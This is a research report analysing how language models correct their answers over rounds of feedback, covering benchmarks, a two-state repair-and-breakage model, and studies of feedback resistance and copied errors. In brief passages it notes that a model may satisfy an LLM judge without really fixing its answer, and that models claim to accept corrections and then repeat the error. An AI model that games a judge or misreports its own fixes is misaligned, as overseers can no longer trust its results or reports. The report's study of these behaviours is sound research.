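| Issues resolved | Large model, no feedback | Large model, feedback | Small model, no feedback | Small model, feedback |
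|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helps in every comparison. The small model gains many more points than the large one, partly because it has more left to resolve. But of the issues that remain without feedback, feedback helps the large model resolve about two thirds in both settings, and the small model 61% of the planted errors and 36% of the real issues.

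The large model scored 86.3% without any feedback, while self-refinement achieves almost nothing on RefineBench, but the two tasks are very different. A planted error sits in an otherwise good answer, and the model may simply know that the claim is wrong. On RefineBench, the model has to find faults in its own answer against a checklist it can't see, and it gets credit only if it fixes all of them. Gemini 3 Flash also had the unusual advantage of looking for errors that another copy of itself had planted.

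The figures for real conversations need more caution. Human annotators agreed well with the judge on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but on real conversations kappa was only 0.24. Users often say that something is wrong without saying what, so nobody can be sure whether a revision fixed it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only feedback that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which was 47.9% of what they found. They dropped cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan, which adds a requirement instead of pointing out an error. Such requests are very common in ordinary use.

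Earlier researchers concluded that user feedback was too noisy to help much, but the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggests this may be because they asked a model to choose the better of two revisions. The study gave a model judge pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the issue. When the large model wrote the revisions, the judge chose the right one in 54.6% of pairs with planted errors and 34% of pairs from real conversations. When the small model wrote them, the figures were 80.9% and 54%. A benchmark that scores correction by overall preference could therefore miss real improvement, a problem that checking each requirement separately avoids.

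### Why do models get closer to perfect on RefineBench?

The contrast between the benchmarks comes partly from how their results are described. All 34 models on RefineBench are "suboptimal" after five rounds in the strict sense, because none reaches 100%. Most end far from perfect, and only models in the strongest third come close.

A real difference remains when the same model is tested on both benchmarks. GPT-4o and o3-mini were tested on both, and each time their score was the share of tasks they got fully right.

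| Model | Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Meeseeks (2025) | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | – |
| GPT-4o | RefineBench | 8.3% | 44.9% | 55.7% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini | Meeseeks (2025) | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | – |
| o3-mini | RefineBench | 19.5% | 74.8% | 92.2% | 98.2% |

GPT-4o and o3-mini both start much lower on RefineBench than on Meeseeks, but by round 3 they score higher on RefineBench, GPT-4o by less than three points and o3-mini by 14. Since the same models ran on both benchmarks, the choice of models can't explain the contrast between them. Reasoning effort can't explain it either, because o3-mini ran at high effort on Meeseeks and only medium on RefineBench.

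The scoring rule is the same on both benchmarks, so it doesn't explain the contrast. MultiCodeIF also suggests that scoring isn't the cause. Its average gives partial credit, which should make high scores easier to reach, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended at 83.4% there and at 93.3% on RefineBench under the all-or-nothing rule. Lenient judging could still raise RefineBench scores, because GPT-4.1 has to decide whether an essay covers a point, whereas a program that counts words applies a fixed rule.

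Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B made most of their round 2 gains from seeing the previously hidden checklist, which confirms that much of the steep rise on RefineBench comes from new information. Meeseeks already gives most requirements in the prompt, so the errors left for feedback to correct are different. A model may easily meet a requirement it had never seen once it is told about it, but a requirement it missed in the prompt is more likely to be hard for it.

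To allow for this, one can compare round 2 of RefineBench with round 1 of Meeseeks, since by then the model has seen the items it missed. Over the next two corrections, GPT-4o fixes 39% of its failures on RefineBench and 32% on Meeseeks, while o3-mini fixes 87% and 47%. The hidden checklist may explain most of the difference between the benchmarks for GPT-4o, but a large gap remains for o3-mini, the stronger model.

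The most likely explanation for that gap is the type of requirement. A strong model that knows the subject can usually add a missing point to an essay, but that knowledge doesn't help it hit an exact length. The planted errors in the study of user feedback are also easy to fix, because changing a word or a clause is usually enough. The large model had resolved 95.6% of them after a single correction.

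However, exact counts can't be the whole explanation. Few of MultiCodeIF's 27 types of requirement involve a count, yet most of its gains still came in the first two rounds, and the better of the two models ended at 83.4%. Like Meeseeks, MultiCodeIF puts the requirements in the prompt from the start, which again suggests that errors are harder to correct when the model made them despite having the instruction. But code differs from essays in many other ways, and none of these benchmarks varies only the type of requirement, so it's unclear how much of o3-mini's gap comes from counting and how much from other differences between the tasks.

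## Why does the improvement curve flatten?

A pass rate can stop rising because each correction breaks about as many responses as it repairs, or because the model can rarely repair the failures that remain. The two causes can produce exactly the same curve. No longer revising responses that already work helps with the first cause but not the second.

### The two-state model

Suppose a benchmark has the model revise every response after every round, including the ones that passed. The retention rate, $r$, is the probability that a passing response still passes after the revision, and $c$ is the repair rate of the failing ones. If $p_t$ is the pass rate after $t$ corrections, so that $p_0$ is the round 1 score, then

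$$p_{t+1} = r\,p_t + c\,(1 - p_t)$$

The first term is the share of responses that passed and still do, and the second is the share that the model has just repaired. The pass rate stands still at the level $p^*$ where losses equal gains, which means $(1-r)\,p^* = c\,(1-p^*)$. Solving for $p^*$ gives

$$p^* = \frac{c}{1 - r + c}$$

Subtracting $p^*$ from both sides of the first equation shows how the pass rate approaches this limit:

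$$p_{t+1} - p^* = (r - c)\,(p_t - p^*)$$

Each correction multiplies the remaining distance by $r - c$. The steps therefore shrink by the same factor each time, so the curve rises steeply and then levels off.

With $r = 0.95$, $c = 0.25$ and a round 1 score of 35%, the model keeps about 33 of the 35 responses in every 100 that passed and repairs about 16 of the 65 that failed, for a pass rate of 49.5%. The next correction raises the rate to about 60%, the one after that to 67%, and further rounds bring it closer to a limit of 83%. At that limit, the model breaks about four of the 83 passing responses in each round and repairs about four of the 17 failing ones, so the pass rate stays the same although individual responses keep switching between pass and fail.

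The starting score doesn't affect the limit, and a model that starts above its limit scores lower with each revision. The limit is also very sensitive to breakage. In the example, doubling the repair rate to 50% raises the limit from 83% to 91%, while cutting breakage from 5% to 1% instead raises it to 96%.

The improvement curve flattens because a model with a high pass rate has many correct responses that another round of correction can break and few failed ones that it can repair. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that at a pass rate of 75%, the repair rate must be three times the breakage rate to avoid a net loss, and at 95% it must be 19 times the breakage rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect that is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

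### How well the model fits

The formulas come from *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which calls $r$ the confidence level and $c$ the critique score. The researchers tested self-correction in eight language models, ranging from small open ones like Llama 3 8B to GPT-4 Turbo. They used mostly questions with a right answer, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice tests, though one of the eight datasets was IFEval. After each answer they simply asked the question again, for five rounds.

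They estimated $p_0$, $r$ and $c$ from a single revision and compared the curve that the formulas predict with the measured one. In their charts the two curves lie close together, and accuracy approaches the predicted limit without passing it. However, they don't quantify the error, and they ran only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset because of the cost.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Yang and colleagues chose the first answers themselves, so that Llama 3 8B started with 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of them right. Accuracy ended up at the same level each time, as the formulas predict. When they used the prompt "Are you sure?" on mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting score.

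Yang and colleagues' set-up makes the formulas more likely to fit, because the language model was given only its latest answer and nothing from earlier rounds could change the two rates. In an ordinary chat, a model also gets every earlier failed attempt and complaint. They left correction with outside feedback to future work.

*Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) comes closer to guided refinement and measures both rates at every step. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 revised plain-language descriptions of old business programs. To test a description, a language model answered questions about the program from the description alone, and a question passed if the answer agreed with the code. Failed questions guided each revision, while a separate, fixed set measured progress. The table covers 785 of these fixed questions, on 13 programs.

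| Revision | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Failing questions repaired | Passing questions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 81.9% | 63.4% | 5.2% |
| 2 | 81.9% | 89.4% | 56.3% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 90.6% | 28.9% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 91.2% | 24.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 92.9% | 43.5% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 32.1% | 1.8% |
| 7 | 93.5% | 93.2% | 37.3% | 2.9% |

The last revision repaired 19 questions and broke 21. Opus 4.6 was still repairing more than a third of its failures at that point, so the flat pass rate greatly understates how much each revision changed.

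The repair and breakage rates from the first revision alone predict a limit of 92.4%, and the curve they imply stays within about one point of the measured curve throughout. The close match is partly luck, since the rates were not constant. Both fell, but the limit depends only on the ratio between them. Erata and colleagues also ran the experiment only once, and they used fixed questions rather than requirements set by a user. Their results support the arithmetic of the two-state model more than any particular forecast for a benchmark like Meeseeks.

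How quickly the curve flattens also gives some evidence of whether a language model is revising its old answer or writing a new one. A model that ignored its old answer each time would have equal retention and repair rates, and its pass rate would reach the limit after one correction. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in self-revision over as many as five passes, with the information gained from each extra pass falling to nearly zero after the first. But a model that fixed a few easy errors at the first correction and could never fix the others would show the same pattern.

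### When passing responses are left alone

Because Meeseeks ends a task once the response passes, $r = 1$ and the limit becomes $c/c$, or 100%. The pass rate follows

$$p_t = 1 - (1 - c)^t\,(1 - p_0)$$

If the model stopped working on each question once its answer was right, the same starting accuracy of 35% and repair rate of 25% would bring it to 99.7% by round 20. A repair rate of 10% would still bring it to 91%. When Yang and colleagues stopped each question at the first correct answer, accuracy rose well past the old limit towards 100%.

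Yet Wang and colleagues found that nearly all models still fell short on Meeseeks after 20 rounds. If every failed task had the same chance of being repaired in each round, a large shortfall would remain only if that chance were very low from the start. A model that went from 35% to just 80% in 19 corrections, for example, would be repairing only about 6% of its remaining failures each time. On the 2025 version, GPT-4o and o3-mini repaired several times that share with their first correction.

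If each task's repair rate stays fixed over the rounds, a lasting plateau therefore needs tasks that differ in how repairable they are. (The rate for a given task could also fall as failed attempts pile up in the conversation, which is a separate problem.)

An example with three groups of tasks shows how the curve flattens. Suppose a model gets 40% of tasks right on the first attempt. In each round of correction, it repairs each unsolved task in another 40% with probability 0.5, and each unsolved task in the last 20% with probability 0.01.

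| Corrections so far | Pass rate | Share of remaining failures repaired by the latest correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | – |
| 1 | 60% | 34% |
| 2 | 70% | 26% |
| 3 | 76% | 18% |
| 5 | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 1% |
| 19 | 83% | 1% |

The first three corrections bring the pass rate to 76%, and the next sixteen add only about eight points. The overall repair rate drops from 34% to 1%, even though the rate for each task stays constant, because the easier tasks pass early and the later corrections are almost entirely attempts at the hard ones.

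A changing pool of cases can distort other averages too. In *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), a study of how language models repair configuration files for computer systems, the average number of accumulated regressions appears to dip in later rounds. This happens because the cases with the most regressions tend to end early and drop out of the average.

Some repair loops do split tasks this sharply between those passed early and those that use every attempt. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) gave GPT-4o up to four attempts at writing configuration files. It passed 83% of tasks in one or two attempts and used all four on 16%, so it finished only about one task in a hundred on the third. Other loops show no such split, at least in the early cycles. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*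 (2026), language models translated descriptions into SysML v2, a formal language for engineering designs, and a checker returned the errors. Each early repair cycle removed about two thirds of the remaining failures. Too few failures were left in later cycles to estimate a rate, so they may still have included a small group of very hard cases.

Real tasks probably spread over a whole range of difficulties instead of falling into three groups. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out what a spread does when a model makes repeated independent attempts. If the chance of success on one task is $q$, the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-q)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. The average over tasks can shrink far more slowly. If $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

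$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^k\,dq = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

After 19 attempts, 5% of tasks are still unsolved, and it takes 99 attempts to get down to 1%.

The tasks with tiny $q$ determine how slowly the average failure rate falls. If the density of tasks near $q = 0$ is proportional to $q^{b-1}$, the rate eventually follows a power law, falling in proportion to $k^{-b}$. Halving the failures then takes twice as many attempts when $b = 1$, but about ten times as many when $b = 0.3$, because more of the tasks are nearly impossible.

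Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on small language models solving 128 mathematics problems and on attempts to get leading models to answer 159 harmful prompts. Success on each problem or prompt followed the exponential pattern, while the average mostly followed the power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful prompt within the number of attempts allowed. It had no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the average, so its curve rose faster than a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same slow improvement for any set of tasks in which enough have success rates near zero.

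These results describe independent attempts. They also apply to rounds of correction if each task has its own repair rate that stays constant from round to round, which is a strong assumption when the model can see all its earlier failures. But they show that a curve can flatten badly without any ceiling below 100%.

### What the published scores can and can't show

A repair rate calculated from two successive scores, $(p_{t+1} - p_t)/(1 - p_t)$, is a net rate, because any responses that broke in the same round cancel out some of the repairs. The next table compares the net rates on Meeseeks and RefineBench. These rates were calculated for this report from the task-level scores and do not appear in the benchmark papers.

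| Model | Benchmark | 1st correction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | Meeseeks (2025) | 36% | 18% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Meeseeks (2025) | 20% | 14% | – | – |
| o3-mini (medium) | RefineBench | 69% | 69% | 58% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | RefineBench | 40% | 20% | 24% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | RefineBench | 51% | 26% | 11% | 9% |

The rate falls over the rounds in every row, though not always at every step. On RefineBench, GPT-5 repairs about half of its failures at first but only 9% by the fourth correction, when o3-mini still repairs almost half. Either GPT-5 is left with a group of tasks that further feedback barely helps with, or it breaks nearly as many answers as it repairs.

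These scores can't settle which. Two quite different accounts fit o3-mini's three Meeseeks scores exactly:

- The model repairs 55% of its failures in each round but also breaks 14% of the responses that passed.
- The model never breaks a passing response. It repairs 69% of one group of failures in each round, and it can never repair another group, which makes up 20% of all tasks.

Both level off at about 80%. They also agree at every later round, so running the benchmark for longer would not separate them.

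A benchmark's rules sometimes help decide between the two explanations. If the 2025 version of Meeseeks ended a task once it passed, as the current version does, later rounds couldn't have broken responses that had already passed, so such breakage can't explain the flattening in the task-level rate. RefineBench's written procedure doesn't include this rule, so both explanations remain possible there.

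Even in Meeseeks, the model can break requirements it had already met while correcting a response that hasn't passed yet. Suppose a response meets nine requirements and misses one, and the model fixes the missed requirement half the time and keeps each of the other nine with probability 0.95, independently. It then gets the whole response right only 32% of the time, because $0.5 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.32$. In the task-level score, this looks the same as a requirement that is harder to fix.

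Reitich uses a 2024 result from Huang and colleagues to show how little can be inferred from before-and-after totals. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right at first, and 183 after one round of self-correction. It could have corrected anywhere from zero to nine wrong answers while breaking eight to 17 right ones, so its repair rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. In another test by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195, but the procedure never revised answers that were already right, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four.

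Recording the result for each task before and after a correction removes this ambiguity. It gives four counts: tasks that passed both times, failed both times, went from fail to pass, or went from pass to fail. In one of Reitich's own experiments, Llama 3.2 retried 500 arithmetic problems after reading another model's worked solutions. Its accuracy fell by 16 points because it corrected 32 wrong answers but replaced 114 correct answers with wrong ones. When a task has several requirements, each requirement needs its own before-and-after record, since a response can fail in both rounds for different reasons.

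Those counts distinguish breakage from a lack of repairs, but they don't show why repairs become rare. In a single run, the repair rate could fall because only hard tasks are left, or because every task gets harder as the conversation goes on. Running each task several times from the start would help distinguish these explanations, since hard tasks should fail repeatedly while easy ones should get stuck only occasionally. Starting a fresh conversation from a late failed response would then show how much the earlier attempts had contributed to the difficulty.

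Reitich's experiments suggest that differences between tasks and what happened in earlier steps can matter. He grouped arithmetic problems by the number of nested operations and used rates from one sample to predict accuracy in another. When the new sample contained only one of the groups, predictions from a single pair of rates for all problems were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points when each group had its own rates. He also tested whether knowing only that an intermediate answer was right or wrong is enough to predict the effect of the next step, as the two-state model assumes. This information was enough for good predictions on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 points.

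### A limit or slow progress?

A plateau within the allowed rounds may not be a limit. The mixture with 83% after 19 corrections would reach 95% after about 138. If the hard group's repair rate were exactly zero, the mixture would never rise above 80%. After 19 corrections, the two curves are only 3.5 points apart.

A benchmark the size of Meeseeks, with 700 tasks, could detect that difference. The hard group would have 140 tasks, and at a repair rate of 1% the model would finish about 24 of them in 19 corrections. At 0.1% it would finish fewer than three, which is hard to tell from none. Even if 140 tasks went through ten more corrections and all 1,400 attempts failed, the average repair rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.2%.

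A success rate of 0.2% is hardly more useful than zero to someone waiting for an answer, but the difference helps in working out what is wrong. A model that occasionally succeeds can evidently do the task, so more attempts or a better way of using them might help. If the rate is truly zero, the requirements may contradict each other or the verifier may reject every correct answer, and in either case no number of corrections will help.

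Stopping rules make the distinction even harder to see. *Does Fixing Break Security?* suggests stopping when the pass rate has risen by less than half a percentage point in two consecutive rounds. Applied to the mixture, it would end the loop after the ninth correction, at 82%. Stopping there is a sensible way to save money, since the next ten corrections would add less than two points, but it would be wrong to report 82% as the most the model can achieve.

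## Why do models repeat an error they have been told about?

A model that fails again after clear feedback may be copying its earlier attempt, which is still in the conversation. It may give its original answer such a high probability that the feedback doesn't change the output, or it may lack the skill to do what the feedback asks. These causes all produce the same low repair rate but need different remedies.

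### Ten rounds with an answer key

The most thorough experiment on this question is in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses exam questions and arithmetic. A language model, the solver, answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a feedback model that could see the correct answer (and the worked solution, where the dataset had one) explained the mistake. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and the feedback on them in its prompt, until it got the answer right or had used up ten rounds.

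The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems, two of trivia questions, three multiple-choice exams, and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one in base 16.

Jiang and colleagues compared three grades of feedback:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
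- an explanation by the solver itself, which saw the correct answer while writing it
- an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which saw the same information

A filter masked the correct answer in the explanations, so the solver couldn't simply copy it.

Better feedback helped a lot. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, 26.7 points more than with the bare statement. On GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, it reached 96.5%, up 10.6 points.

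Even so, progress slowed sharply after two to four rounds, and every solver levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call its target accuracy, the score of an ideal model that makes full use of the feedback. They define it only in words, but it presumably counts a question as solvable unless the feedback or the question was faulty. After ten rounds, the best solvers were still 15 to 25 points below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Both versions of Claude were close to perfect on ordinary multiplication, but no solver got more than 20% right in base 16.

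Jiang and colleagues left out instruction following because they wanted tasks with a clear right answer. A language model acting as judge can be unreliable, and a solver may end up satisfying the judge without fixing its answer. This is a good reason to leave out requirements like tone, but a program can check a word count or a forbidden word, so the same experiment could be run on requirements of that kind. Until someone does this, applying their results to Meeseeks takes some guesswork.

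### What counts as resistance

To find out why some questions stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges with Claude 3.7 and label the cause of each failure. The label "feedback resistance" means the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback.

| Task | Claude 3.7 | Feedback resistance | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
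| AIME 2024 | thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | standard | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | standard | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | standard | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Resistance accounts for 63% to 100% of the remaining failures, and two human annotators agreed with o4-mini on 96% of the errors they checked. But some of the failure percentages probably rest on very few questions. For example, the GPQA figures for Claude with thinking match six out of seven and one out of seven.

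The label also covers both a solver that ignores a correction and one that tries to follow it but gets the new calculation wrong. The instructions to o4-mini included a separate label for problems beyond the solver's abilities, but it is hard to tell from a transcript whether a model couldn't do something or just didn't.

One of the published examples is convincing. The problem asks how likely a random point in a rectangle is to lie closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4, assuming that the points closer to the centre form a rectangle with sides half as long. GPT-4.1 mini explained that the boundaries are generally slanted lines, each halfway between the centre and a corner. When the researchers asked Scout if it had updated its understanding, it said yes and restated the point about slanted lines correctly. It then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.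 (The right answer is 1/2, because each slanted line cuts its quarter of the rectangle into equal halves.)

Another example is much weaker. Asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, Scout answered wheat. It gave the same answer after feedback from GPT-4.1 mini to find the crop that actually started the revolution. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Norman Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico, so Scout's answer may well have been right and the answer key wrong.

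Doubtful questions don't seem to be the main problem, because different models mostly get stuck on different questions. Of the 163 MMLU Pro questions that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, all three failed on only 30. The overlap was 2 out of 29 on GPQA and 5 out of 14 on AIME, the highest proportion of the three benchmarks.

### Confidence in a wrong answer

Jiang and colleagues expected a model to resist feedback more when it was confident. In the first version of their paper, they measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens (word fragments) in its answer. This average predicted fairly well whether the first answer was right, but not how much feedback would help.

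Token probability depends on wording as well as content. A model that is certain the answer is 1/4 can write "the probability is 1/4" or "so we get 1/4", and each wording gets only part of the total probability. The revised paper therefore uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers vary in meaning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to the same prompt and grouped them by final answer. If $P_i$ is the estimated probability of group $i$, the semantic entropy is

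$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log P_i$$

If all 50 samples give 1/4, then $H = 0$, even if the model words them differently. If the probability is split equally between 1/4 and 1/2, then $H \approx 0.69$, and more disagreement raises it further.

With this measure, Jiang and colleagues did find a link. After feedback, Llama 3.3 and Scout eventually corrected almost none of their initial failures where entropy was lowest, but between 40% and 80% where it was high.

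That doesn't show that confidence causes the resistance. According to the paper, the model produced the 50 samples after reading the feedback. A model that still gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample after feedback is almost certain to give it again in the next round, so low entropy is nearly the same thing as resistance. Measuring entropy before the feedback would be a better test because it would show whether confidence precedes resistance.

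When a model says "you're right, I'll fix that", it is not a reliable sign that the next answer will be better. Across all models and tasks, the solvers said they understood the feedback more than 95% of the time and said they would update their view more than 96% of the time, but they often failed anyway. Agreeing with a correction is easy for a model that has learned to be agreeable.

Other explanations fit the results less well. Llama 3.3 was not consistently more resistant to correction on well-known subjects, which the researchers identified by Wikipedia page views. Harder problems didn't produce more resistance either. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although its initial accuracy was lower on the six-digit problems.

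### Forcing a different answer

Multiple-choice questions can help separate repetition from missing skill. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that is told only that its answer was wrong can try the others and be right by round 4 without knowing any science. With only this feedback, Maverick solved about 86% of the questions in ten rounds. On most of the others, it must have kept returning to options it had already tried. Jiang and colleagues also saw in their logs that solvers often stayed with one or two options round after round.

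The researchers tried two ways to stop Scout and Maverick from repeating errors. One was to raise the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often. It started at 0 and rose by 0.15 in each round. The answers became more varied, but accuracy barely improved, because there are many more wrong answers than right ones.

The other method combined the rising temperature with rejection. In each round, the solver produced 25 answers, and the software removed any that matched an earlier wrong one. The software then picked one of the remaining answers at random, or one of the original 25 if none remained. This worked better on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset.

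The shortfall on GPQA is remarkable because each question has only three wrong options. Leaving aside malformed answers, a solver that still fails after ten rounds must have had at least seven rounds in which it produced 25 answers without a new option. By the last round the temperature was well above 1, which normally gives a lot of variety. On those questions, the solver very strongly preferred certain wrong options.

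With open questions, by contrast, rejecting a few wrong answers leaves many others, so the solver has to be able to produce the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times by itself. The table covers the questions it got right in fewer than about 10% of those attempts.

| Task | Such questions | Right in round 1 | Right after feedback | Share of all unsolved questions |
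|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 86% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% | 76% |
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% | 61% |

The last column is calculated from the number of questions and the final accuracy that the researchers report for each difficulty level. With feedback, Llama 3.3 solved most of the questions it could hardly ever answer alone. But most of the questions it never solved were also of this kind, so much of the apparent resistance to feedback occurs where the model has little relevant knowledge or skill. On some of these questions, it may instead strongly favor a wrong answer.

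### A failed attempt in the transcript

Copying is easier to study in models that use tools. When a model's command fails, the surrounding software usually adds the command and the error message to the transcript and lets the model continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that adding this text made six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) more likely to write the same command again.

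In one run, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters tried to save a converted distance to a file. It wrote an invalid command, got an error, and wrote the same command four more times until it ran out of steps.

Gumaan compared the probability of the failed command before and after it appeared in the transcript with its error message. Among four candidate commands, including the correct one, the failed command's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. If the models had always chosen the most likely next word, they would have reproduced the failed command exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

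Adding a failure to the transcript does two things at once, because it puts the text of the command where the model can copy it and it tells the model that the command failed. Gumaan separated them with a third transcript, in which the software only acknowledges the command and doesn't say whether it worked. Let $a$ be the failed command, $C$ the transcript before it, $C_{\text{neutral}}$ the transcript with the command and the acknowledgement, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ the one with the command and the error message. Then

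$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{fail}})}{\pi(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}{\pi(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{fail}})}{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes the command. The first term on the right is the effect of having the text in view, and the second is the effect of reading that it failed. A model that learned from the error would have a large negative second term.

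For the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the total is 13.9 in natural logarithms, with 11.7 from the text and 2.2 from the error message. This means the failed command became about a million times more likely, from a tiny starting point. The error message added to the repetition, perhaps because it mentions the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second test, where models repaired short Python programs, the error message did push them away from the faulty code, but copying was far stronger. Overall, the text accounted for 83% of the effect.

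Neither an error message that named the right argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed commands made a measurable difference. Quoting the failed command in the message made repetition more likely. When Gumaan replaced the command with a short description of what had gone wrong, most of the effect disappeared, and a bare note that an attempt had failed worked about as well.

The finding about quotes is relevant to Meeseeks, where the feedback repeats the faulty text. In the example with 72 comments, "mom prouds of you" appears in both the model's answer and the correction. Repeating the phrase helps the model find the error but also gives it a second copy to imitate.

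Deleting failed attempts from the transcript can make a model repeat them more often. In trials where the half-billion-parameter Qwen model chose its own commands on 24 tasks, 31% of its failed commands exactly repeated an earlier failure. When failures were deleted, this rose to 80%. The model always chose the most likely next word, so the same transcript led to the same mistake. Some randomness in its choices would have weakened this effect.

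Reducing repetition also did little to improve the results. Blocking commands that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%. In one case, the model kept the faulty command and added pieces of the error message to it. Blocking repeats freed up steps, but a model this small often couldn't make use of them.

### Do large models copy their mistakes too?

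The six models are tiny by current standards, and the effect shrinks as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, it falls from 23.9 for the smallest model to 13.9 for the largest, because the larger models copy less, not because they read errors better. A line through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 38 billion figure mainly to warn against relying on it, and didn't test any large model.

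There is separate evidence that mistakes earlier in a conversation worsen large models' answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the model's own earlier response or as a suggestion from the user. They report that performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding. In smaller models, performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

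Nam and colleagues found that even implausible inserted errors, which the model would not have made by itself, could mislead it. This is hard to explain by confidence. However, nobody in these conversations told the model that its earlier answer was wrong, so it had some reason to stay with it. These results therefore show that earlier text influences the model, but not that this influence outweighs a clear correction.

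Reasoning before answering may reduce the influence of earlier errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long tasks with many steps and found that inserting errors into the history made later errors more likely, even in large models. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show this effect, even when every earlier step was wrong. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the effect was shown in histories with inserted errors, without a real environment in which mistakes have consequences.

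In the study of user feedback by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the large model fixed most of the planted errors even without feedback, although it could have copied the faulty text from its context. A capable model can evidently avoid repeating an error in its context when it can otherwise get the answer right and the repair is small.

### Errors that nobody points out

*TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle their own wrong conclusions over many turns. It is based on the board game Turing Machine, in which the player has to find a secret three-digit code. The player proposes codes and tests them against several of the game's verifiers. Each verifier checks one hidden rule, such as whether two digits are equal, and answers only pass or fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the models' conclusions about each hidden rule from their written reasoning and judged whether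 they were correct.

After a model first drew a wrong conclusion about a rule, the error persisted in 53% of cases for o4-mini at high reasoning effort, 87% for GPT-4.1, 93% for DeepSeek-R1 and 99% for Qwen2.5 7B. o4-mini won 32% of its games when an error persisted, compared with 88% when it had made no errors or had fixed them.

These rates overstate how often models repeat an error when they return to it, because they include rules that the model never revisited. DeepSeek-R1 never returned to the rule after 86% of its first errors. Among the rules that models did revisit, the error persisted in about half of cases for DeepSeek-R1, 28% for o4-mini and 70% for GPT-4.1. Failing to revisit a conclusion is a weakness, but it is different from repeating the conclusion after a correction. Players in the game get no direct notice that a conclusion is wrong and have to work it out from later passes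 and fails.

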